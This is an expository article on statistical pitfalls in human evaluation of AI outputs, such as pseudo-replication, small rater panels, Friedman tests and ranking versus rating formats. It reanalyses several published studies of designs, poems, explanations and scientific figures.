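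They recommend more raters, more items and clearer instructions. When they gave raters more detailed instructions and collected new ratings for an existing set of texts, the raters agreed with each other more. Reducing noise increases statistical power, as collecting more judgments does, and it may be cheaper.

More recent studies have similar designs. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 language technology conferences in which people judged longer AI-written texts. The median number of raters was three, and the median sample was 170 outputs. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The two surveys covered different tasks and used different definitions, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the earlier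 24%, but there is no sign of improvement.

*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) describes a study that planned its sample size by simulation. The study defined power as the chance of recovering the correct ranking, rather than the chance of a significant result. In 300 simulated studies, a sample of 60 recovered the correct ranking 87% of the time, and a sample of 80 did so 92% of the time. The researchers had set a target of 90%, so they took 80 as the minimum and aimed for about 100. A ranking can be correct even when no neighbouring items differ significantly, so these numbers don't apply to a study that plans to test each pair.

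### Averaging, modelling or resampling

A team that already has several judgments per rater can avoid pseudo-replication in three ways.

The simplest approach is to average each rater's judgments of each system and run the test with one row per rater. This works whatever the correlation $\rho$ between a rater's judgments, so there is no need to estimate it. Judging more items still helps, because it makes each rater's average less noisy. A drawback is that a rater with five judgments counts as much as one with 500.

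Results from a mixed model can generalise to new items as well as new raters, and the model is better suited to data where raters judged different items. But it needs enough raters to estimate how much their preferences vary.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, treats the sample as if it were the population. To bootstrap the ten-rater study, a computer draws ten raters at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a rater, it includes all of that rater's judgments. The computer recalculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

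Simulations must draw whole raters, keeping each rater's answers together. In the example, nine of the ten raters prefer A to C on all eight items, so A wins 72 of 80 comparisons, or 90%. Resampling raters gives an interval from 70% to 100%. Resampling the 80 comparisons separately gives a narrower interval, from about 82% to 96%, because it treats each rater's repeated answers as new evidence.

Bootstrapping can't make up for a lack of raters either. With three raters, one resample in nine consists of the same person three times. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is also too small, by about 18% on average with three raters and 2% with 24.

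Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores that raters judge many items. They used safety and toxicity ratings, but preference data has the same problem. In each simulation, they created two artificial models from human ratings and made one worse by randomly changing some of its answers. They then tested whether the other model matched human judgments better.

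In one dataset, all 123 raters had judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. In another dataset, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, including accuracy. Pandita and colleagues tried no sample sizes between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

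### Resampled votes and split panels in TRIG

Pseudo-replication doesn't always change the result. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 24 unpaid participants which of two images had the more realistic texture. Each participant judged 200 pairs, with ties allowed, for a total of 4,800 votes. The images came from eight AI generators and two sets of real photographs. The researchers ranked the ten sources by the share of comparisons each won, counting ties as half a win. They used the ranking to check TRIG, an automatic measure of texture realism.

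The rank correlation between the measure and the human ranking was −0.75 across nine sources (negative because a lower score means a more realistic texture). Resampling individual votes gave a 95% interval from −0.817 to −0.550, and resampling whole participants gave −0.817 to −0.567. The intervals are almost the same, which suggests that differences in taste between participants had little effect on this correlation.

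Both intervals, however, treat the nine sources as fixed. Estimating how well the measure would rank other generators requires treating the sources as a sample. With only nine, a standard approximation gives an interval from about −0.94 to −0.17, which more votes would not narrow.

Xu and colleagues also split the participants at random into two groups of 12 and compared the two rankings. Over 2,000 such splits, the median rank correlation was 0.917. A smaller group gives a noisier ranking, so they used a standard correction to estimate the full panel's reliability at 0.957. The estimate was 0.937 for the eight generators alone, without the easily recognised photographs.

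Resampling votes shows how much the ranking might change if the same 24 people judged other pairs. Splitting the panel is closer to what most readers want to know, because it tests whether different people produce the same ranking. But both halves come from the same group of volunteers, so their agreement doesn't show that other kinds of people would agree.

Some pairs of systems may also not differ even when the ranking as a whole is highly reliable. The confidence intervals of several generators overlap, and the intervals may be too narrow because Xu and colleagues calculated them by resampling single votes. They say that preferences were nonetheless consistent for two pairs of generators. In one pair, participants preferred SiT-SDE to SoFlow by 27 votes to 18, with 38 ties. Even if all the votes were independent, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.23.

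In the other pair, participants preferred DiT to StyleGAN-XL by 42 votes to 16, with 44 ties. The p-value is about 0.001, or 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs of generators. If votes by the same participant had a correlation of 0.3, the p-value would rise to about 0.004, or 0.12 after the correction. Xu and colleagues do not report that correlation, so it is unclear whether the difference is significant after the correction.

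### When a small study finds no difference

Suppose ten raters vote six to four for system A over system B. The p-value is 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer A runs from 26% to 88%. The result is compatible with a strong preference for either system, so it is not evidence that the two are equally good.

To show that two systems are practically equal, a team must decide what difference is too small to matter and then show that the confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 55 to 45 in either direction and people are evenly split, the team needs about 1,050 independent votes for an 80% chance of success. Showing equality can take far more raters than detecting a clear preference.

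When the required number of votes exceeds the budget, Lee recommends describing the comparison as underpowered and reporting the smallest margin it could have detected. Lee also suggests estimating the margin from a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, A wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval from 50 votes runs from about 42% to 70%, so the right number could be under 100 or in the many thousands. It seems safer to calculate power for a range of plausible preferences, as Card and colleagues recommend. They also warn against calculating a study's power from its own result, since that only restates the p-value.

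### Why significant results exaggerate

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. If 70% of people prefer A and a study has ten raters, the sign test gives a significant result in A's favour only when at least nine of them choose A. These significant results therefore show a preference of either 90% or 100%, with an average of 92%. The average measured margin over an even split is then 42 percentage points, when the true margin is 20.

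Statistically significant results exaggerate a preference less as power grows. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 65% of people prefer one system. Studies of 25 people have about 30% power, and those that reach significance show an average preference of 76%. Studies of 100 people have over 80% power, and the average for the significant ones is between 66% and 67%.

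If the true difference is very small, a significant result may favour the wrong system. When 55% of people prefer A, a study with ten raters gives a significant result less than 3% of the time, and about one in six of those results favours B.

The problem gets worse when researchers publish only significant results, because readers then never see the smaller differences that would balance the exaggerated ones. A team that plans its next study using the margin from a small significant one will also recruit too few raters. If it expects a preference of 92% and uses the formula for one vote per rater, it will recruit about ten people, but if the true preference is 70%, it needs 47.

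## Experiments that compare ways of asking raters

A team can make its results more precise by recruiting more raters or by changing how it questions them. Several research groups have had people judge the same material using different question formats to see which gives the most consistent answers.

### Two measures of consistency

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree about individual items, compared with what chance would produce:

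$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between raters who judged the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters each choose between A and B on ten items and agree on eight, so $D_o$ is 0.2. If their 20 votes split evenly between A and B, two votes drawn at random differ 53% of the time, and alpha is 0.62. If 18 of the 20 votes are for A, two random votes differ only 19% of the time, and alpha is −0.06, although the raters still agree on eight items. For ratings, an ordinal version of alpha gives more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

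Split-half reliability measures whether a second run of the study would give the systems similar scores. As in the TRIG study, the researcher repeatedly splits the data into two random halves, correlates the systems' results in one half with those in the other, and averages the correlations.

Alpha can be low while split-half reliability is high, because individual disagreements cancel out in an average. If single ratings from two raters correlate at 0.2 across systems, averages of 30 ratings correlate at 0.88 and averages of 150 at 0.97. These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between single ratings and $m$ is the number averaged. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Conversely, if raters agree about which outputs are good but every system produces equally many good ones, alpha is high and split-half reliability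 is near zero.

### Which format is more consistent?

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) compared rankings with ratings for summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from AI systems and one human-written reference. Raters either scored each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked the five without ties. Separate studies covered coherence and repetition. In each study, three raters judged all the summaries for each block of five articles, and nobody judged more than one block. Each study therefore had 60 raters and 1,500 judgments.

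| Quality judged | Format | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence, and rating was more reliable for repetition. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the more reliable format needed only about half as many judgments in each case to match the other's reliability, even though the split-half figures look close.

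Most of the repetition ratings were 7, which meant no repetition. A rater who saw five summaries without repetition still had to put them in order, and may have done so arbitrarily. Some raters said the summaries were hard to rank because most of them avoided repetition well. But Steen and Markert offer this explanation only as speculation, and they didn't test a ranking task that allowed ties.

The alpha values for the two formats are also not directly comparable, because differences in how generous raters are lower alpha for ratings but not for rankings. A fairer comparison would convert the ratings to preferences first.

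Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using Chinese paintings instead of AI outputs. They recruited 15 experts, five for each of three genres. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and colour. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. Alpha was 0.373 for the pairwise choices and 0.309 for the choices implied by the ratings. The split-half reliability of the painting rankings was 0.836 for the pairwise choices and 0.757 for the ratings.

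According to Zhao and colleagues, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) similarly found that raters agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

Some of the advantage in the painting study may have other causes. Anyone who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale must leave at least 18% of all pairs tied. The experts also always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made the comparisons.

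The pairwise task also took the 15 experts far longer, about 108 hours in total compared with seven for the ratings, because each expert made 3,060 choices but gave only 250 ratings. Doubling the number of experts who gave ratings would bring the total rating time to about 14 hours and, by the Spearman–Brown formula, raise split-half reliability to about 0.86, which is higher than the pairwise figure. Pairwise comparison therefore makes sense if experts are scarce, but ratings are the better choice if hours are limited.

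Ranking several outputs at once takes less work than comparing them in pairs, since one ranking of five summaries orders all ten pairs. In Steen and Markert's study, ranking gave more reliable coherence judgements than rating did in the same working time. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but caught up as raters spent more time.

Steen and Markert also found that, for the same number of judgments, results were at least as reliable, and usually more so, when each rater had their own articles than when several raters judged the same ones. Changing the format doesn't prevent pseudo-replication. When they simulated studies in which the same three people judged all 100 articles and the systems were equally good, t-tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

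### Do different formats favour different outputs?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, choose between pairs of the same answers. Across 500 pairs, the preference implied by the ratings matched the direct choice 41% of the time. The two formats gave opposite preferences in 14% of pairs, and in the other 45% one format produced a tie and the other a preference.

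People who use the same format also disagree. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's direct choices and the combined choices of three others, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Agreement between the two formats, scored the same way, was 63%. Switching formats therefore seems to have caused little disagreement beyond what already existed between raters.

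The format can still change which system scores higher. Bansal and colleagues used AI feedback to improve a chatbot in two ways, one based on ratings and the other on pairwise choices. People then judged each version's answers against those of a reference chatbot. When they chose between answers directly, the rating-based version's win rate was 5.3 percentage points higher than the original chatbot's, and the choice-based version's was 11.2 points higher. When they rated each answer separately, the gains were 5.0 points for the rating-based version and 4.3 points for the choice-based version.

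Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six evaluation methods at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. Four of the methods produced scores, and the other two collected spoken and written comments. All 20 raters could comment, but each used only one scoring method, with five raters per method. They judged eight answers to the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" on ten criteria, including correctness and readability. The researchers had chosen one good and one bad answer from the 20 written by each of four language models.

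| Method | Rater's task | Models, best to worst by total score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quality estimation | Rate each text from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 26 minutes |
| Agreement with criterion | Say whether a text meets each criterion | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral | 33 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the best and worst of four | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous | 38 minutes |
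| A/B testing | Choose between two texts | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral | 61 minutes |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but it came second in their best-worst scores. Differences between the methods may also partly reflect differences between the people who used them. The ratings of the three lower models ranged only from 2.72 to 2.89 on the five-point scale, so another five raters could easily have ranked them differently.

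The methods agreed more closely about the eight individual texts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the bad answers were nonsense. One consisted only of punctuation and the letters A to E. Of the 28 pairs of texts, 15 contain one readable and one nonsense text. Popp and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two methods ranked the three nonsense texts below the other five but otherwise ordered the texts at random, their average tau would be 0.54.

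The same problem affects their test of validity. They compared each method's total scores with a computer measure of how similar each text was to a reference answer, and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.64. They conclude that all four methods are valid, but raters recognising the nonsense would be enough to explain most of these correlations.

### Costs and difficulties

At €12 an hour, raters in Popp and colleagues' study cost an average of €5.29 each for direct quality estimation, €12.28 for A/B testing and €7.65 for best-worst scaling. Best-worst scaling would probably have cost the most if its raters had judged all ten criteria, but they judged only two.

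Popp and colleagues also estimated how many raters each method would need to compare the eight texts. Direct quality estimation would need 13 raters and cost €69 in total, while the other methods would need 153 to 187 raters and cost €1,044 to €2,297. These estimates depend on effect sizes that are very uncertain because each method had only five raters. The shorter time per rater is therefore better evidence of direct quality estimation's low cost than the estimated totals.

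The interviews revealed different problems with each method:

- Three of the five A/B raters found the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim the texts.
- Raters who used best-worst scaling complained less about repetition, but had trouble deciding which texts were best and worst.
- Two of the five who gave yes-or-no answers wanted options such as "partly true".
- All five who gave ratings were frustrated by having to scroll back to the text.

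Other problems affected every method, so changing from ratings to rankings wouldn't solve them. Many raters were unsure at first whether to judge how well an answer reproduced the source text or how well it answered the question. Nine of the 20 struggled to decide whether a text was "honest", partly because they didn't know what its author intended. Some couldn't distinguish readability from fluency. Raters seldom used the written comment box without a reminder, so researchers who rely on written comments might not discover these problems.

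### Can averaged ratings misstate preferences?

Consistent answers can still misrepresent what raters prefer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging ratings can reverse even a single rater's preference between two systems. In an invented example, a rater values each output on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every output from system X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of system Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. The rater values X's outputs more on average (3.0 versus 2.6), but Y gets the higher average rating (3.5 versus 3.0).

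This kind of reversal can happen only when the systems are less than one step apart, because the difference in their average rounding error must be larger than the true difference between them. It is also unlikely if a system's outputs vary much in quality. If each system's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least half a step, and few are near the ends of the scale, the average rounding error differs between systems by less than 0.005 of a step. Unequal steps and ceiling effects are more serious risks.

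Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's other objections don't depend on rounding. Averaging assumes that a rater judges a system by the average value of its outputs. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, this holds if the rater's preferences meet four conditions:

1. The rater can compare any two systems, even if only to say that they are equally good.
2. The preferences are not circular.
3. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X's and Z's outputs is exactly as good as Y.
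4. Mixing the same share of a third system's outputs into both systems doesn't change which one the rater prefers.

The fourth condition can fail if a few offensive outputs make a chatbot unusable. Someone who prefers one chatbot to another may have no preference once both occasionally produce such outputs. Averaging across raters also requires them to agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each.

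As an alternative, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing each rater several outputs from each system and asking for the percentage chance that one system is better. They tested this with 90 online workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3, using five prompts per worker. Based on earlier research, they expected raters to prefer each size of GPT-3 to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's. Answers to the percentage question matched all five expectations, while average ratings matched only two.

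This supports the argument less than it appears to. The four models' average ratings were in the expected order, but two of the three differences between neighbouring sizes were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out low power as the reason, but they calculated the power from the study's own results, so low power remains a possible explanation. In the remaining mismatch, raters scored the largest model 0.39 points above the human writers, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

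Steen and Markert's results show no sign that averaging reversed preferences. Average ratings and average ranks put the five sources of summaries in the same order for repetition. For coherence, they differed only in how they ordered the human-written summaries and one AI system, and the gap between those two was not significant in either format. This doesn't prove that either average matches what readers want, since both combine judgments of single outputs into a score for the system.

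Popp and colleagues' data show why that step matters. Luminous's good answer had an average rating of 4.22, higher than GPT-4's two answers at 3.98 and 3.90, but Luminous's bad answer was nonsense and scored 1.40. GPT-4 has the higher average overall, but if these scores decided pairwise votes between the two models' answers, each model would win two of the four comparisons. Someone who can generate several answers and keep the best might prefer Luminous, while someone who needs every answer to be usable would prefer GPT-4.

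Replacing ratings with rankings doesn't solve this problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win most pairwise comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails badly. They also point out that no equivalent theorem justifies averaging ranks.

### When to rank and what else to ask

Ranking helps most when differences are small but noticeable and raters use the scale differently. The average rating given by each of Zhao and colleagues' experts ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and each expert's share of ratings of 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect the paintings, since each panel judged a different genre. Pairwise choices improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. When many outputs are equally good, as many summaries were on repetition, allowing ties or using ratings seems best.

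Rankings don't show how far apart the outputs are, but a few ratings can supply a scale. For each genre and quality, Zhao and colleagues selected up to six paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely, and used them as fixed points to convert the pairwise results to scores from 1 to 5. Two conversion methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

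Ratings don't provide a universal scale either. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns against comparing average ratings from separate listening tests, because each test's context affects the scores. Raters' standards may also drift over time.

A high rating, like a high ranking, doesn't guarantee that an output is good enough for a particular purpose. In Popp and colleagues' study, Luminous's good answer had the highest average rating and won the most A/B comparisons, but only two of the five people who gave yes-or-no answers considered it complete.

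## Small rater panels in four studies from 2026

Four studies from 2026 used panels of 5 to 28 people to compare AI-made designs, poems, explanations and scientific figures. Three used Friedman tests, but they differed in what each row of the data table represented, so their p-values support different conclusions.

### Designers from one freelance network

For the Human Creativity Benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues recruited 28 professionals in 13 countries from Contra, a network of freelance creative workers. The researchers selected them by skill for five domains: desktop apps, landing pages, brand images, advertising images and product videos. The paper reports five raters per domain, which adds up to only 25, so some domains must have had more. The benchmark compared four AI models in each domain.

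The prompts followed three phases of a designer's work. In ideation the designer looks for a direction, in mockup they develop it, and in refinement they ask for specific edits. For each prompt, a rater voted on all six pairs of outputs, then scored each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. Hopkins and colleagues call one rater's work on one prompt a tournament.

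They ran a Friedman test on the ratings for each domain and phase, with these p-values:

| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop apps | 0.0010 | 0.3231 | 0.1134 |
| Landing pages | 0.0000 | 0.3697 | 0.4678 |
| Brand images | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0033 |
| Advertising images | 0.0010 | 0.0056 | 0.0398 |
| Product videos | 0.0010 | 0.5446 | 0.1375 |

Nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05, and eight remain significant after Holm's correction. The ninth, for the refinement of advertising images, is 0.0398, above its corrected threshold of 0.0071. Taken at face value, these results indicate that the models differed in every domain during ideation, but later only in the two image domains.

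The meaning of these results depends on what the blocks were, which the paper doesn't specify. The p-value of 0.0000 for landing pages helps narrow down the possibilities. With four models and five raters as blocks, $Q$ cannot exceed 15, and the chi-squared p-value cannot fall below 0.0018. A p-value that rounds to 0.0000 needs at least eight blocks, but each phase of a domain had only about five raters and six prompts. An exact test could produce such a value from five raters, but only if their rankings were almost identical.

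Each block was therefore probably a single tournament, and there were 30 tournaments for landing pages in ideation. If so, the same few people supplied all 30 blocks, which is pseudo-replication. The p-values would then be too small as evidence about other designers, and Holm's correction wouldn't fix this.

### Low agreement and small p-values

Kendall's $W$ ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 for advertising images and landing pages. The table compares the reported p-values with those that the same $W$ would give with five raters as blocks:

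| Domain and phase | W | Average rank correlation | p-value with five raters as blocks | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0010 |
| Advertising images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.0056 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.0398 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.0000 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.3697 |
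| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.4678 |

Five raters who ordered the models at random would produce an average $W$ of 0.2, so the lowest values are close to chance.

Low agreement can still give a significant result if there are enough blocks. A test of four models needs a $W$ of about 0.52 to reach the 0.05 level with five blocks, but only 0.09 with 30.

For advertising images, $W$ rises from phase to phase, but so does the p-value, from 0.0010 to 0.0398. Each phase had 30 tournaments, and for a fixed number of blocks, a higher $W$ should give a lower p-value. $W$ and the p-values must therefore come from different sets of ranks. $W$ may measure agreement within each prompt, while the Friedman test combines the prompts. If raters agreed somewhat about each landing page but a different model did best each time, $W$ would be moderate and the p-value large, as in the mockup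 phase.

Hopkins and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each model in each domain and phase. Of the 60 values, 12 are negative and only four exceed 0.5. For landing pages in ideation, where the Friedman p-value is smallest, the four models' alphas lie between −0.06 and 0.08. Such low alphas are compatible with a small p-value because alpha for a single model measures whether raters agree about which of that model's outputs are better. If a model does equally well on every prompt, its alpha will be near zero even if all the raters prefer it to the other models.

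### Why the counts differ

The paper's text and its released files give different amounts of data:

| | Text | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 93 | 95 |
| Pairwise votes | 5,940 | 3,174 |
| Ratings | 5,940 | 2,116 |
| Written comments | 3,675 | 2,247 |

The vote and rating totals in the text and the files seem to differ mostly because they were counted differently. A tournament produces six votes and 12 ratings (four outputs on three questions), so the 5,940 ratings in the text correspond to 495 tournaments. Those would contain 2,970 votes, half the number in the text, which suggests that each vote was counted twice there, once for each of the two models. In the files, one rating record holds all three scores for an output. The 2,116 rating records (four per tournament) and 3,174 votes (six per tournament) both correspond to 529 tournaments.

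That leaves a gap of 34 tournaments and two prompts. Hopkins and colleagues say they dropped incomplete responses, so the files may include material they left out of the analysis. The difference in written comments remains unexplained.

All of the roughly 15,000 professional judgments in the paper's headline figure come from 28 people. The figure is the sum of the votes, ratings and comments given in the text, so it appears to count every vote twice.

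### Korean poems judged by literature students

Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, tested whether instructions about form could make AI poems read more like human ones. Five native Korean speakers majoring in Korean literature each ranked the poems in 40 triplets by how naturally they read as human-written poetry, without knowing where the poems came from. Each triplet contained a human poem and two by the language model GPT-5.2. One AI poem came from a basic prompt, and the other, "refined" poem came from a prompt with five added instructions, such as to vary line lengths and endings.

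A first place earned two points and a second place one, so a type of poem could get up to 80 points from each rater:

| Rater | Basic AI | Refined AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 31 | 46 | 43 |
| Rater 2 | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| Rater 3 | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| Rater 4 | 26 | 45 | 49 |
| Rater 5 | 26 | 43 | 51 |
| Mean | 26.2 | 45.0 | 48.8 |

Park and colleagues used the triplet as the block in their Friedman test. They added up the five raters' points within each triplet, which gave 40 rows instead of 200 and avoided counting the same triplet five times. The test gave p < 0.001, and in follow-up signed-rank tests with a Bonferroni correction, both the human and the refined poems scored higher than the basic ones (p < 0.001 each). This is good evidence that the same five readers would also prefer refined to basic poems in other triplets made the same way.

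Analysing the same data with raters as blocks tests whether other readers would agree. Four raters gave the human poems the most points, one gave the refined poems the most, and all five put the basic poems last. The rank sums are 6, 9 and 15, so $Q$ is 8.4, $W$ is 0.84 and the exact p-value is 0.0085. This is also evidence that readers of this kind share an order of preference. But five raters are too few for the sign test to confirm a difference between any two types of poem.

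Agreement looks much weaker for individual poems, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.378, because only the totals combine 40 rankings each.

### A p-value of 1.0 does not mean equal

The comparison of refined and human poems gave a corrected p-value of 1.0. Park and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't establish equivalence, and they claim only that the instructions narrowed the gap. The value is less conclusive than it sounds because corrected p-values are capped at 1. With three comparisons, the uncorrected p-value could have been anything from about 0.33 to 1.

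The raters' totals are also consistent with a real difference between the human and refined poems. The human poems received 3.8 more points than the refined ones on average, and four of the five raters favoured them. For comparison, the human poems led the basic ones by 22.6 points. A 95% confidence interval based on the five differences between human and refined poems runs from about −1 to 9 points, so such readers may find the refined poems as convincing as the human ones or noticeably less convincing.

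Park and colleagues didn't ask raters which poem they liked best, which also limits the conclusion, because a poem can read as human without being good. The raters judged poems from only one AI model.

### Explanations judged by computing students

The third study treated each participant as a block. In *Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts*, Liu, North and colleagues (2026) studied maps that place documents on a screen according to their content. Their system, CAPE, explains a document or group of documents by describing its content and its position relative to its neighbours. They compared CAPE's explanations with lists of keywords and with explanations that the same language model, GPT-4o, generated from content alone.

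The ten participants, recruited from a university mailing list, were six PhD students, three master's students and one undergraduate. Nine listed computer science as a background. Each participant ranked three explanations by helpfulness for each of eight patterns on a map of 216 news documents. The eight included two patterns of each type, such as clusters and outliers.

Liu and colleagues averaged each participant's ranks over the eight patterns before running the Friedman test, so the table had ten rows instead of 80. The test gave $Q = 19.54$, close to the maximum of 20, with $W = 0.98$ and p < 0.001.

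Exactly that value of $Q$ results if nine participants each put CAPE first, content-only second and keywords last on average, and the tenth tied CAPE with content-only. In that case, the sign test comparing CAPE with content-only would have nine participants in favour of CAPE, none against and one tie, giving p = 0.004. All three comparisons would remain significant after Holm's correction, as they did in Liu and colleagues' signed-rank tests.

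Averaging each participant's rankings makes the preference look more uniform than it was. The $W$ of 0.98 describes only how similar the participants' averages were. With each ranking as its own row, $W$ would be at most 0.84. CAPE came first in 64 of the 80 rankings and content-only in the other 16, so 80% is the better estimate of how often CAPE gives the most helpful explanation.

The participants also rated the explanations on five qualities. CAPE scored significantly higher than content-only for overall usefulness and helping people understand positions on the map. The differences in clarity, relevance and specificity were not significant, and Liu and colleagues describe those ratings as comparable. With ten participants, there is reason to treat that conclusion as cautiously as the comparison between refined and human poems.

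This study supports conclusions about students with similar backgrounds looking at these eight patterns, but it provides little evidence about other maps because all the patterns came from one. Participants could easily recognise the keyword lists, and may have guessed that the explanations mentioning positions came from the researchers' own system. Liu and colleagues note that they measured perceived helpfulness, not whether the explanations helped people analyse documents more accurately or quickly.

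### Scientific figures with two or three experts each

For GENFIG1, Guan and colleagues asked nine researchers, who had each published in language technology or computer vision, to judge figures for 106 papers. Each paper had six versions of its opening figure, the published original and five made by AI. All five AI methods used GPT-4o mini, the image generator GPT-Image-1 or both. Three produced images and two produced code to draw the figure.

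Only two or three experts ranked the six figures for each of the 106 papers, so there were between 212 and 318 complete rankings. Guan and colleagues report 636 ranked judgments, but this is the number of figures (106 × 6) and doesn't count each expert's ranking separately.

GENFIG1 didn't use a Friedman test, and one with raters as blocks would fit its design poorly because each expert saw a different selection of papers. In the poetry and document map studies, every rater judged the same items, so differences between their rankings reflected differences between people. Suppose one GENFIG1 expert mostly ranked simple flowcharts, which an AI method draws well, and another mostly ranked complex diagrams, which it draws badly. Their average ranks for that method would differ even if they had the same taste. The averages would also be less precise for an expert who ranked fewer papers. Durbin's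 test doesn't suit the design either, because it is for rankings that leave out some systems, and every GENFIG1 ranking included all six.

A table with one row per paper would work better. Averaging the two or three experts' ranks for each paper gives 106 complete rows and a test that generalises to other papers. The test would still treat the nine experts as fixed, and papers that share an expert would not provide independent evidence about the views of other researchers. To generalise to other papers and other researchers, the analysis would need a model with terms for experts and papers.

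Guan and colleagues scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The human figures scored 0.79, the three image methods between 0.40 and 0.45, and the two code methods about 0.20. Two reciprocal ranks for the same paper differ by at most 0.83, so with 106 papers the standard error of an average difference is at most about 0.08. The human figures led the best AI method by 0.33, more than four times that, so this result hardly needs a formal test. The differences among the three image methods are much smaller and could well be due to chance.

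Some experts may have recognised the original figures, since the papers came from leading conferences in their field.

### What a Kendall's tau of 0.50 means

Experts who ranked the same paper had an average Kendall's tau of 0.50 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.60. Without ties, a tau of 0.50 means that two experts put 75% of pairs in the same order, or about 11 of the 15 possible pairs for six figures.

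Much of this agreement could come from the large differences in quality. If two experts always ranked the human figure first, the three image methods next and the two code methods last, but ordered the methods within each group at random, their average tau would be 0.73. The reported value is lower, so it doesn't show that the experts agreed at all about which image method was best.

Tau also describes agreement between two individual experts, not the reliability of the final scores. If single rankings correlate at 0.60, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average of two experts and 0.82 for three. These figures apply to the ranking for one paper. The overall scores combine 106 papers and should be more reliable, at least for these nine experts.

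### Taste or error?

Hopkins and colleagues argue that professionals' disagreements about creative work often reflect taste, and that researchers should preserve them. Park and colleagues say that readers of poetry may legitimately disagree because they use different criteria. Guan and colleagues attribute disagreement to both technical judgment and personal preference.

The Friedman test can't distinguish random error from differences in taste, because both kinds of disagreement between raters lower $Q$ in the same way. If the disagreement is random error, averaging more raters brings the result closer to a single correct ranking, which suggests that an AI company could train a model towards one standard. If it reflects taste, more raters give a better estimate of how preferences are divided, but the average ranking may suit nobody, which suggests letting users steer the model.

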